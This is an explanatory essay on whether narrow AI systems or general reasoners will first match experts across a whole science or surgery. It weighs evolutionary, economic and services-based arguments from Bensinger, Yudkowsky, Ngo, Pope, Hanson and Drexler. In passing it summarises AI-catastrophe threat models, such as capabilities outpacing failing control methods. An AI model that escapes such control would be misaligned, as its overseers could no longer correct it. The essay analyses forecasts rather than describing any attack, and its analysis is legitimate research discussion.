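# Narrow AI systems and general reasoners in the hard sciences and surgery: can a narrow system match experts, and which is likelier to be built first

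## What the question asks, and what counts as matching an expert

AI systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat two of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, can only play Go. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT write code, translate, and answer questions about chemistry or contract law. Both kinds of system have reached expert level at something, but we don't yet know which kind will first do a whole scientific or surgical job. The first machine to do everything a chemist does might be useless at geology, or it might be one that could also have learned geology.

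Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, took a position on this question in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a post from April 2023. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human thought, is likely to end in catastrophe. The distinction between narrow and general systems matters to his argument because he thinks the danger comes from systems with general scientific ability. If people could automate chemistry with a system that had no wider reasoning ability, they could get much of the benefit while staying below the level of generality he fears.

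### Bensinger's claim and his forecast

Bensinger named two abilities that he expected people to automate only after building AGI of a certain strength, if ever. One is open-heart surgery with a high success rate in a messy, non-standardised, ordinary surgical environment. The other is matching smart human performance in one hard science "across all the scientific work humans do in that field". Because of these qualifications, neither a robot that performs one fixed procedure on a carefully prepared subject nor a program that predicts a reaction's yield better than any chemist would count.

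He suspected that someone could, in principle, build a narrow system that has either of these abilities but lacks the basic mental machinery for reasoning about all the hard sciences. In practice, he very strongly expected general reasoners to acquire them first, for the same basic reason, he wrote, that general intelligence evolved so early.

If a narrow system did all of chemistry next year, when no general reasoner could, that would prove the statement about possibility and refute the forecast. If a general reasoner got there first, the forecast would hold, but the statement about possibility would stay open, since nobody would have shown that the narrow system cannot exist. Bensinger also words the forecast more confidently ("very strongly expect") than the possibility ("suspect"), so the forecast most needs testing.

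Part of Bensinger's reasoning concerns what thinking about the physical world requires. AlphaGo considers only sequences of Go positions. A chemist's hypotheses are about physical reality, which no computer can simulate in full detail, so the chemist has to choose a level of description (electrons, molecules, the flask, the whole apparatus) and spend nearly all available thought on the few questions that bear on the problem. Bensinger argued that the heuristics for making these choices must be very general because the problems are so varied, whereas AlphaGo's can be specific to Go. His argument is plausible for science as a whole but weaker for a single science, where the problems vary less, and his own concession about what is possible in principle leaves room for heuristics that cover only chemistry.

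### Narrow systems and general reasoners

A narrow system is an AI that is competent at one task or in one field and far below a capable human outside it. A general reasoner is an AI whose reasoning works across many fields, including ones its makers did not build it for. Many systems fall between the two. Bensinger remarked that human brains are not perfectly general, and that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, is more general than AlphaGo.

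Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), turned this into a scale with five steps above zero. AlphaGo is on the first step, mastery of one task. They put Waymo's driverless car on the second, because driving combines several related tasks, and the chatbots of 2022 to 2024 on the third, because they succeed in several unlike domains. The fourth step requires most human cognitive domains and the fifth all of them. Their scale refines an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, which has only two classes, "narrow" and "general", and counts only non-physical tasks towards generality, so a system that can't hold a scalpel could still count as general. Bensinger's surgical example involves physical work, and he later made clear that his scientific example does too.

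His term for the general end is "STEM-level AGI", by which he means AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. This machinery is distinct from knowledge, so a STEM-level AGI could be bad at physics because, like many clever people, it had never learned the subject.

The bar for STEM-level AGI is much higher than the bar for a general reasoner. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a follow-up from May 2023, Bensinger wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did not have all of this machinery, and that he was not confident either way about whether models of its kind would become as good at science as smart humans. A model can therefore be a general reasoner without being a STEM-level AGI. If such a model can do some scientific task before any narrow system can, the result supports the direction of Bensinger's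 forecast but is not the event he forecast.

### Language models, reasoning models and fine-tuning

The main candidates for general reasoners today are language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually from a very broad collection. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections when a prediction is wrong. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Developers don't label which facts belong to chemistry and which to law. The network learns both because they help it predict the next words.

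In fine-tuning, developers take a trained model and train it further on data from one field or task. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a general model further trained on a large collection of radiological images. A related method rewards the model for each correct answer. This suits mathematics and programming particularly well, because a program can often check answers in those fields without a human.

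A reasoning model is a language model with further training of this sort, which teaches it to work through a problem in a long chain of steps before it answers. The same assessment gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the extra steps answered "sugar cube" and gave a lengthy justification. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, ruled out the pencil and the candle because being high up and being drowned have little to do with how people make or use them, and answered "coffee bean". The extra steps take computing time, and they can drift off the problem or become repetitive.

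### How to classify a mixed case

Fine-tuning blurs the line between the two kinds of system. Suppose a company takes a broad language model and trains it further on chemical reactions until it plans syntheses as well as a good chemist. The finished model should be classified by how it performs outside chemistry, not by its broad origin or specialist purpose. If it can still work through an unfamiliar problem in seismology or cell biology, it is a general reasoner with specialist training. If the extra training has left it far below a capable human everywhere else, it is a narrow system. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a practical sign of a narrow system is that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure it after even a small change in context or specification.

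Reasoning ability is different from knowledge, so a fair examiner would give the model the relevant textbook chapter, as one would for a chemist asked about earthquakes, and see how the model uses it. The problems also have to be new to the model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts François Chollet's argument that benchmark scores measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general reasoning ability. Unfamiliar problems are hard to find for a model trained on much of the internet.

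Other authors' labels also do not settle whether a system is narrow. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is narrow by the test above because it is of no use in geology. The *International AI Safety Report* lists it as "general-purpose" AI because people can adapt such models to several tasks in biology.

If the fine-tuned chemistry model fails outside chemistry, it counts as narrow under the test, even though its makers built it from a general system. A record of which kind came first should also include that history, because a narrow system that nobody could have built without a general reasoner is poor evidence against Bensinger's forecast.

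### What "fully doing science" requires

Readers found "STEM-level" unclear. One complained that STEM is a domain, not a level, so the phrase might mean the level of a bright school pupil, someone with a doctorate, or all of humanity at a hundred times its normal speed. Another, commenting on *An artificially structured argument*, asked which human the comparison is with, what "basic mental machinery" excludes, and whether the definition includes the robotics needed to run experiments.

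Bensinger answered that the system must be at least as scientifically productive as a human scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a field that requires a good understanding of the physical world. The kinds of work he listed are applying abstract theory to real phenomena, turning scientific ideas into new technology, planning experiments and running the equipment for them, and coming up with new ideas that prove both true and important. He did not require the system to reach the level of a Nobel prize or beat humans at everything. He tentatively suggested comparing it with the top 5% of Americans with doctorates in these subjects. He answered the robotics question with a plain yes.

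In the follow-up post, Bensinger conceded that "basic mental machinery" is vague and instead defined STEM-level AGI as AI that matches smart human performance across all the work in one hard science. A narrow system could meet that definition. Worse, no observation could then count against the forecast that STEM-level AGI will come before the automation of a whole science, because any system that could do all of one science would already count as STEM-level AGI. He defended the definition by saying that, as a strong default, he expects any AI that capable to generalise to the other sciences, but that is close to the point in dispute. The forecast is testable only under his first definition, and only if a system's breadth is measured separately from its success in its own field.

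Tests of expertise rarely come near this threshold. By late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, leading models scored over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law, but answering examination questions is a small part of a chemist's work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that existing benchmarks for AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance. Any claim that a system "matches experts" therefore needs to be checked for which experts it was compared with, on which tasks, and with what tools and time.

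### Three grades of success

An AI system can match experts at one well-defined task, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. A set of tools can cover many of the tasks in a field, with a human scientist choosing among them, combining their results and doing the rest. A single system can reach whole-field performance, which means matching a productive human scientist across all the kinds of work done in one science. Bensinger's forecast concerns only whole-field performance, so success at one task, whether by a narrow system or a general reasoner, does not show whether he is right.

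The distance between the grades is easy to underestimate, and some arithmetic helps. Take a project that occupies a chemist for 100 days, and suppose that a tool does 30 days' worth of the work instantly. Seventy days remain, so the project goes 100/70, or about 1.43, times faster. In general, if a tool does a share *f* of the work in no time at all, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

which gives 1.43 at *f* = 0.3, 2 at *f* = 0.5 and 10 at *f* = 0.9. Computer engineers know this as a case of Amdahl's law. A tool can be superhuman at its task, thousands of times faster than any person, and the project as a whole still goes less than one and a half times faster, because the other 70 days have not changed.

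The same formula shows why a set of tools is worth more than each tool used alone. If three tools each do a different 30 days of the project, any one alone gives a speed-up of 1.43. Two together leave 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5, and all three leave 10 days, a speed-up of 10. Most of the gain comes from the last tool, and the work that remains is likely to be the work that people found hardest to turn into a well-defined task.

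The formula simplifies real research. It counts time and ignores quality, and it assumes that nobody has to check the tools' output. If the three tools replace 90 days of work but the chemist needs 10 days to verify the results, 20 days remain and the speed-up falls from 10 to 5. The formula can also underestimate the speed-up. A good prediction may spare the chemist a month of experiments that would have failed, so the tool's true share is larger than the step it performs. At *f* = 1 the formula has no finite value, but research would still take time, because reactions take hours and cell cultures take days. With a system that could perform the whole field's work, no step would wait for a human, and a laboratory could run as many copies of it as its computers and equipment allowed.

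The arithmetic fits surgery less well. A chemist can hand over part of a project and work on something else. But if a machine performs 90% of an open-heart operation, by time, and a surgeon has to stay at the table because the other 10% could come without warning, the hospital saves little of the surgeon's time.

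## Human evolution as evidence that general reasoners come first

Bensinger's reason for his forecast, that general intelligence evolved so early in the history of human technology, takes up one bracketed sentence of his post. Other passages supply the argument behind it, which has four steps:

1. Natural selection never favoured skill at astrophysics or category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), because our ancestors practised neither.
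2. Human brains can do both, as well as chemistry, geology and the other sciences.
3. So a search aimed at other problems, such as finding food and getting on with other people, produced a general ability that covers the sciences before it produced any brain specialised for one science.
4. Engineers who train AI systems also carry out a search, so they will probably arrive at a general reasoner first too.

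"Search" here means any process that tries variations and keeps those that do better. In evolution, genes vary, and the variants whose bearers leave more offspring become common. Engineers mostly use gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's connections, each meant to reduce its errors. Neither process requires anyone to know beforehand what a good solution looks like.

The first two steps are facts, and so is the order of events in the third, since no known animal does chemistry and nothing else. But this order may reflect what was easy for evolution to produce, or only what helped animals survive. The conclusion about engineers follows only in the first case.

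### Car design and red cars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Bensinger's institute, had made a similar argument in September 2021, in a typed debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about whether an AI could do valuable scientific work without becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky recalled an older dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many fields. He had told Hanson that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex, which handle sight and the coordination of movement, but no "Car Design Cortex". People design cars with abilities that evolved for something else. He thought that GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had since supported his position, because it had a simpler design than the systems he had defended to Hanson and generalised across more domains.

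The brain regions in this example also support the opposite expectation. Natural selection favoured good eyesight for hundreds of millions of years, and brains have a region largely devoted to it. If long selection for a task tends to produce special machinery for it, then training a system on chemistry for long enough should produce special machinery for chemistry.

Yudkowsky also argued that a search with a narrow target can produce abilities outside that target. In his example, nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones. The system may never encounter a blue car, but the two tasks have so much in common that a search for one ability gets the other "whether you like it or not".

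That is true of paint, which has nothing to do with driving. The difference between chemistry and geology is larger than a difference in paint, but how much larger is disputed. Board games show that skill at one game can stay quite separate from skill at another, even when a single method can produce both. AlphaGo could not play chess, and even AlphaZero, whose training method worked for both games, had to be trained from scratch on each.

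Yudkowsky admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what proving theorems, doing science and chipping stone handaxes have in common. Instead, he argued indirectly that people who don't know what two abilities share will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to make the opposite mistake and lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the parts of the brain behind them would be too ready to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Since both biases exist, we can't use either to judge how much one science overlaps with the rest.

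### Easy to find, or never selected for?

General solutions may be easier for a search to find because they help with many different problems. The ability to imagine what an action would cause, for example, helps with hunting, toolmaking and quarrels, so evolution could favor it for all of these reasons, whereas it could favor a brain for chemistry alone only because of chemistry. If this explains why humans came before any narrow scientist, engineers should also find general reasoners first, and Bensinger's inference holds.

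Another explanation is that skill at chemistry did nothing for anyone's survival until very recently, so evolution had no way to produce narrow chemists, however easy they may be to find. Engineers can reward success at chemistry directly. Bensinger himself writes that human brains were not directly optimised for science, whereas engineers can deliberately optimise an AI system for mathematics and engineering. He uses this contrast to argue that AI scientists will quickly overtake human ones, but it also removes much of the reason to expect engineers to produce general reasoners first because evolution did.

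We should expect to find no narrow chemists in nature if general solutions are easier to find, but also if natural selection never favoured chemistry, so their absence can't help us choose between these explanations. Humans' ability to do science is more informative. Abilities that evolved for other purposes turned out to be enough for chemistry and astrophysics, so scientific and everyday reasoning must overlap a good deal.

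Ngo drew a different lesson from the fact that evolution had optimised human brains very little for science. He argued that it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at the things humans did evolve to do, such as gaining power over others. Yudkowsky granted that this was literally true in a broad sense, but said that anyone who did not know what the two abilities have in common would overestimate how far an engineer could improve an AI's scientific ability without it also gaining the other.

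Tasks that natural selection did favour make a fairer test, and for those tasks evolution produced narrow specialists long before it produced general reasoners. Bats were finding insects by echolocation tens of millions of years before humans existed. Ants and bees find their way home over long distances with very small brains. An ant has about 250,000 neurons and a honeybee just under a million, compared with nearly 100 billion in a human (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*). General intelligence came early compared with technology, but very late compared with other abilities of animal brains.

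This record is weaker evidence against Bensinger than it seems, because echolocation is a uniform problem. The physics of sound does not change, and an insect's echo carries the same kinds of clue in every generation, so a fixed, highly specialised solution can work. Early humans faced problems that changed with climate, prey and neighbours, and a general reasoner evolved under those conditions. If more varied tasks favour more general reasoners, the important question is how varied the work of a single science is.

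Ngo and Yudkowsky compared science with proving theorems, which Yudkowsky conceded a shallower system might manage. Ngo suggested that science is harder partly because humans have to understand and judge the results. Yudkowsky added that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often devise experiments. Devising an experiment means searching for a set-up in which rival hypotheses predict different outcomes, and weighing how valuable the answer would be. Ngo thought that all this was a matter of degree. An AI that reads a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, interacts far less with the physical world than one that operates a body. Yudkowsky accepted that a system which only analyses data it did not help collect would lack something important that active scientists have.

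The concession matters less for Bensinger's forecast than it might seem, because he counts planning and running experiments as part of a field's work. Analysing a data file is closer to echolocation, and a narrow system might well do it before a general reasoner does. Work across the whole field is more like the varied life of early humans. Still, the rule that varied problems produce generalists is based on a single lineage of apes, and other rules could fit that one case equally well.

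### Genes, culture and the chimpanzee

Parents pass on their genes but not what they have learned. Ngo called this a bottleneck and thought it helped to explain why humans are so general. Because each child has to learn about the world afresh, natural selection favours brains that can learn in whatever circumstances they meet. He argued that individual humans would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks if genes could carry detailed knowledge. Yudkowsky agreed, and later in the conversation he named the lack of such a bottleneck as one condition under which an AI's abilities might spread to other fields more slowly.

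Developers face no comparable limit. They adjust a network's connections directly and can copy the finished network, with all that it has learned, as often as they like. A system can therefore store an enormous amount of detail about chemical reactions without any pressure to learn quickly in a new field. This is probably the most secure of Ngo's objections, because the two men agreed on it. It removes one cause of generality, though others may remain. Ngo himself thought that a network which memorises more and more patterns has to start representing them more abstractly, and that if its data cover the whole world, it gradually builds a model of the world.

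Later that month Ngo wrote out his views at length, with much of the document about chimpanzees. He expected Yudkowsky to argue that an AI needs a sharp change in how it thinks before it can reason reliably about new problems, and to cite the leap from chimpanzees to humans as the main example. Ngo doubted that such a change had occurred, because the two species' brains are so similar and they diverged so recently. He listed three differences that could explain the leap without it: humans have bigger brains, they have a range of small adaptations (such as infants' attention to language and mimicry) that make them much better at learning from others, and they grow up in a rich culture.

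On this account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence that was never directed at technology. Ngo predicted that chimpanzees with our adaptations for cultural learning, raised in an equally rich culture, could do a range of manual jobs. He cited Washoe, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human family, as moderately impressive but very uncertain evidence. He also claimed that a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, would outdo humans at research, even in new areas of science.

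That species would be a narrow scientist in biological form, so the thought experiment bears directly on Bensinger's forecast. In a further conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky replied that he found such a creature hard to picture and did not expect anything like it in the normal course of AI development. He allowed that someone with far more advanced knowledge could build almost any kind of mind on purpose. Bensinger later drew the same distinction between what is possible and what will come first.

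Yudkowsky answered the point about culture in several ways. He said he had a more detailed explanation of the difference between chimpanzees and humans but would not publish it, because a correct account might help people build AGI. Readers can give that answer little weight. He also argued that AI has an advantage over brains because developers can run more of it. Finally, he argued that complicated histories tend to contain thresholds. Culture was one for humans, and he expected AI to have unforeseen thresholds of its own. Ngo replied that humans will do whatever AI can't yet do, which should smooth out its effects, whereas our ancestors had no cleverer species to learn from.

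These answers bear on how suddenly AI will improve, and much less on whether the first system to do a whole science will be narrow. Yudkowsky even agreed that before AGI there would be money in industries where people do most of the work and AI does one thing that people do worse or can't do at all. Both forecasts allow for people using narrow tools like this.

### The village idiot and Einstein

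Yudkowsky had long held that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the range of possible minds. Ngo used this view to argue against him. Ngo claimed that AI systems will be better at scientific research than village idiots before anyone builds AGI, even though village idiots have the core of general intelligence that, according to Yudkowsky, chimpanzees lack. Since village idiots and Einstein are so alike, Ngo argued, it would be surprising if narrow AI's research ability stopped improving somewhere between them and never reached Einstein's level.

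Yudkowsky rejected the starting point because he suspected that the limit for systems trained without much general intelligence is below the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction. When Ngo offered to replace the village idiot with a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence, Yudkowsky called that a very high standard and said GPT-3 fell far short of it.

He also had a better answer to the claim about the gap. Humanity began to do science when it was only just able to, and perhaps only because a few exceptional people could lead the way. In that case the threshold for doing science lies inside the human range, however narrow that range is. Ngo accepted that someone at the 10th percentile is very unlikely to contribute to scientific progress. So an AI could be better at research than that person and still contribute almost nothing, and it would be no great coincidence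 if its ability stopped short of Einstein's.

Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a test and did not find one. Ngo proposed giving people an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, and that for a fair comparison the people would have to read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit and learn to imitate them. Well-reviewed papers by a narrow AI would not have impressed him either, because he thought that many published papers contribute nothing to science. GPT-3 was also a poor example of a narrow system because, though weak, it was broad. The models that have since overtaken it are broad too. Testing Ngo's claim would require a system that does research in one field and remains incompetent elsewhere.

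### Pope's objection to evolutionary analogies

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, published the most thorough attack on arguments of this type in the same month as Bensinger's post. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope 2023) argues against the idea that AI will suddenly become far more capable across many fields while methods for controlling it fail. Pope's explanation of human history is also relevant to which systems come first.

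Pope distinguishes two processes of learning. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning disappears when they die, and only the slow change of genes carries over. Culture let humans keep some of it. Pope estimates the effect by supposing that a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation. If only one part in 10,000 of the resulting knowledge survives, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution:

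1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 100,000

The inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats one update in a brain as equivalent to one generation of genetic change. But even if the result is a thousand times too large, culture would still be much faster.

Pope concludes that human breadth came from a long effort to widen what he calls humanity's "training data", part of which we know as science, rather than from a small change to the brain's design. By the same reasoning, an AI system should become broad when its data do, and not before. Engineers choose the data, and they should expect breadth from the start if they train a system on most of what people have written. Nothing in human history gives them reason to expect a system trained only on chemical reactions to learn geology.

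Pope goes further and argues that once we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and see that AI development lacks it, we should stop citing evolution in AI forecasts. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since the mechanism is rarely identical in both. That seems right. Pope explains why human abilities grew so fast, but he takes for granted a brain that can learn category theory when taught. Culture can't have created that capacity, since teaching doesn't produce it in other animals, such as crows. His criticism therefore doesn't refute the overlap between everyday and scientific reasoning.

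His comparison of the two searches is harder to answer. Developers do not breed millions of generations of learners and throw away what each has learned, and they could not easily repeat evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16. They expected a better-directed search to need far less computation, because much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. A search with such different computing needs and targets need not produce general and narrow abilities in the same order.

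### One history, seen by its own products

Even a perfect analogy would rest on one planet, and evolution on that planet produced the people who study it. Shulman and Bostrom examined how this affects the argument that AI must be feasible because blind evolution produced intelligence. Whether intelligence evolves on almost every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation will find that it evolved on its own planet. Our existence alone may therefore be no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

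Whether it does depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason, which the two philosophers illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a randomly chosen observer. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times likelier than tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. That makes tails 100 times likelier than heads before you learn your room number, so the two factors cancel and leave heads and tails equally likely.

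The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence is no evidence either way, so we have to look for evidence that observers would not necessarily find. Shulman and Bostrom point to octopuses, crows and elephants. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory, tool use and complex learning separately from us. Such abilities can't be exceedingly hard to evolve from that starting point. But these animals' brains may work in ways that do not extend to human-level thought, just as chess programs do not extend to other tasks. In slides on the subject, Shulman left open the possibility that the step from their level to ours was hard.

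The timing of evolution limits how many such steps there were. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. Humans appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable period, so among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share where it does so at least this early is

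0.8^*n*

which gives 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven and about one in 70,000 for fifty. A long series of lucky breaks is therefore unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step took place in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. This fits Ngo's view that no great redesign separates the two species, although it leaves room for one.

Their paper is about how hard intelligence is to produce, which is a slightly different problem from whether narrow or general systems come first. Any observers would find that general reasoners had evolved on their planet, but they could also find that narrow scientists had evolved earlier, unless such creatures usually prevent general reasoners from appearing. The absence of narrow scientists on Earth could therefore be evidence that general solutions are easier to find, but a single planet provides very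 little evidence. Suppose that narrow scientists come first on 1% of planets with observers if general solutions are easier to find, and on 50% if they are not. Seeing none on Earth then favours the first hypothesis by only 0.99 to 0.50, or about two to one. Even that ratio assumes that natural selection sometimes favours skill at science, and if it never does, the absence of narrow scientists doesn't favour either hypothesis.

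### What is left if the objections hold

If narrow scientists never evolved only because being one would not have helped an organism survive or reproduce, human evolution gives no evidence about which kind of system engineers will build first. It still shows that a process that involves no science can produce an ability sufficient for science. General reasoners may therefore need less special design than one would guess, which gives some support to Bensinger's argument.

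The evolutionary record of specialists such as bats weakens his argument surprisingly little. It suggests that narrow systems will come first on uniform tasks, which he did not deny. His two examples, a whole science and open-heart surgery, are varied tasks.

Ngo's point about genes and Pope's about culture would weaken the argument from evolution more, because they make the forecast depend on data rather than on how searches work in general. General reasoners would come first if broad data turned out to be cheaper than chemical data alone, or more useful even for chemistry, while narrow systems would come first if the chemical data were enough. Experiments that compare broad with narrow training can test this, but evidence from evolution can't.

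If the village idiot argument works, it removes one reason to think that narrow systems must stop improving before they match the best human scientists, but it does not show that they will be built before general reasoners. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the observer-selection objection weakens the claim that general intelligence is easy to find, but not the claim that everyday and scientific reasoning overlap.

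That overlap is the part of the evolutionary argument most likely to withstand all of these objections combined. It gives some reason to expect that a system able to do all of one science could learn the others. But it does not justify expecting general reasoners "very strongly", as Bensinger does. That much confidence would need evidence from the record of AI systems.

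## The opposing forecast: many narrow systems

If skill at chemistry consists of thousands of separate facts and techniques, no single good method of reasoning will produce a machine chemist. Developers will have to supply the facts and techniques bit by bit, and they can finish one field long before they finish all of them. The economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many fields, defended this view of skill. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, later described how a world of specialised systems might work.

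### Hanson on content and architecture

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI. They mainly disagreed about whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, its many small modular ones. Content includes facts and anything else that helps the system direct its attention well. He reasoned that if ability comes mostly from content, and many contributors build that up gradually, no project can get far ahead.

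Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, a project run by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that revised its own problem-solving rules until it could no longer find useful changes. He concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Cyc's staff therefore entered common-sense knowledge by hand, hoping that the system would eventually know enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson found this a reasonable plan, though he admitted that Cyc had only a small fraction of what people know.

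Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would keep little except some simple mathematics, so he denied that it knew anything about Paris. Hanson replied that a person whose every word was swapped for a random one couldn't hold a conversation either. Hanson was right that the test is too strict, but that doesn't show that Cyc understood its entries.

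Hanson also had a more general reason to favour content. Economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and he saw no reason why minds should be different. He compared minds to cities, which work well only when people have got thousands of details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce one that suddenly outdoes New York.

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence for a more unified kind of intelligence was that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Hanson suggested other causes, such as overall differences in brain chemistry or clever people having children with each other. Either way, the correlation is weak evidence about machines, because everyone tested has a human brain and broad experience. We can't infer from their scores what a system trained only on chemistry could do.

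Hanson's position is closer to Bensinger's than it looks. He expected future machines to have broad abilities, which would come mostly from content and computing power. He also thought the most likely source of a sudden acceleration in AI was a digital copy of a human brain, which would be a general reasoner from the start. His argument supports the forecast of narrow systems only if each field's content has to be gathered separately.

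### What both men missed

On 6 December 2008 Hanson called the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture "pure fantasy". The next day Yudkowsky mocked people who planned to buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He thought they were avoiding the work of understanding intelligence. Developers of language models have since done something close to what both men dismissed, with much more success than either seemed to expect.

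Yudkowsky discussed his mistake in the second of his published conversations with Ngo. He said he had concentrated on AI systems that rewrite themselves because they were his strongest answer to Hanson. He had missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier, and "in a more boring way", if systems simply grew larger and generalised. Few people in 2008 expected that applying 10,000 specialised chips to a problem would produce real progress. He still thinks events have favoured his side of the debate.

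Yudkowsky is not a neutral judge of his own debate, but others agree with him. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that Hanson's view implied that each skill would need its own engineering, so deep learning, the training of large neural networks, couldn't work. Hanson's defenders reply that he was right about the importance of data and computing power. In 2011 he wrote that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, a claim that has held up well.

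Both sides have a point. Language models contain an enormous amount of what Hanson called content, but they acquired it from text about nearly everything, without anyone entering it by hand or dividing it into modules. So Hanson could be right that content matters most and the forecast of narrow systems could still be wrong, because the easiest way to acquire enough content for chemistry may be to acquire the content of every other field too.

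### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task. He objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of its own goals. In his model, agents are one product among many, and general ability does not require building an all-purpose agent.

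Drexler's model works because research and development also consists of tasks. As developers automate more of these tasks, they can build new services faster, including better services for AI research itself. Eventually, one service can develop others. Drexler equates general intelligence with this ability to develop new abilities, and attributes it to the collection of services as a whole.

For instance, a chemistry laboratory might need to know which solvents will dissolve a new class of compound. A development service would gather measurements, train a predictor, test it on compounds left out of its training data, and deliver it to the laboratory. The laboratory could then order a second service for interpreting spectra and a third for planning syntheses. A human chemist uses the same brain to learn these skills and to apply them, but Drexler's model separates learning from competence,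 so the finished predictor never has to learn anything else.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave plainer examples in his *Book Review* (2019). A version of Google Translate that was better than any human translator would still only translate. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines, and each is better at its job than we are. They might also build separate systems for writing books, inventing technology and planning strategy.

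This comparison helps most where the tasks have little in common, as with a car, which would gain nothing from a crane's arm. But a system that plans experiments could gain a great deal from one that interprets their results, because a good plan depends on which results would be informative.

Alexander also asked about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense, which they seem to have because they know a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler accepted that such tasks may need a system that has a fairly complete model of the world, reasons across domains, and learns as it goes. He still called that system a service, because he thought it didn't have to be an agent.

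Judged by its breadth, however, it would be a general reasoner. Drexler's summary allows for services "both narrow and broad", so a broad service could be the first to do all of chemistry without contradicting his model. Bensinger's forecast conflicts with a stricter version of the model, in which every service is narrow but the collection covers a whole science. If such a collection could do everything a chemist does without human help, but no geology, it would count as a narrow system, however many services it contained.

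The service that builds other services is the hardest part to keep narrow. It can stay fairly simple if people tell it exactly what to predict and supply the data. If it has to work out what the chemists need, notice when they have asked the wrong question, and find a substitute for missing measurements, it is doing much of what we mean by reasoning across fields.

### Can a science be divided into services?

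In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) was broadly sympathetic to Drexler's claim that AI services will replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. He suggested that deep learning might keep succeeding wherever data are plentiful without learning to reason generally. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

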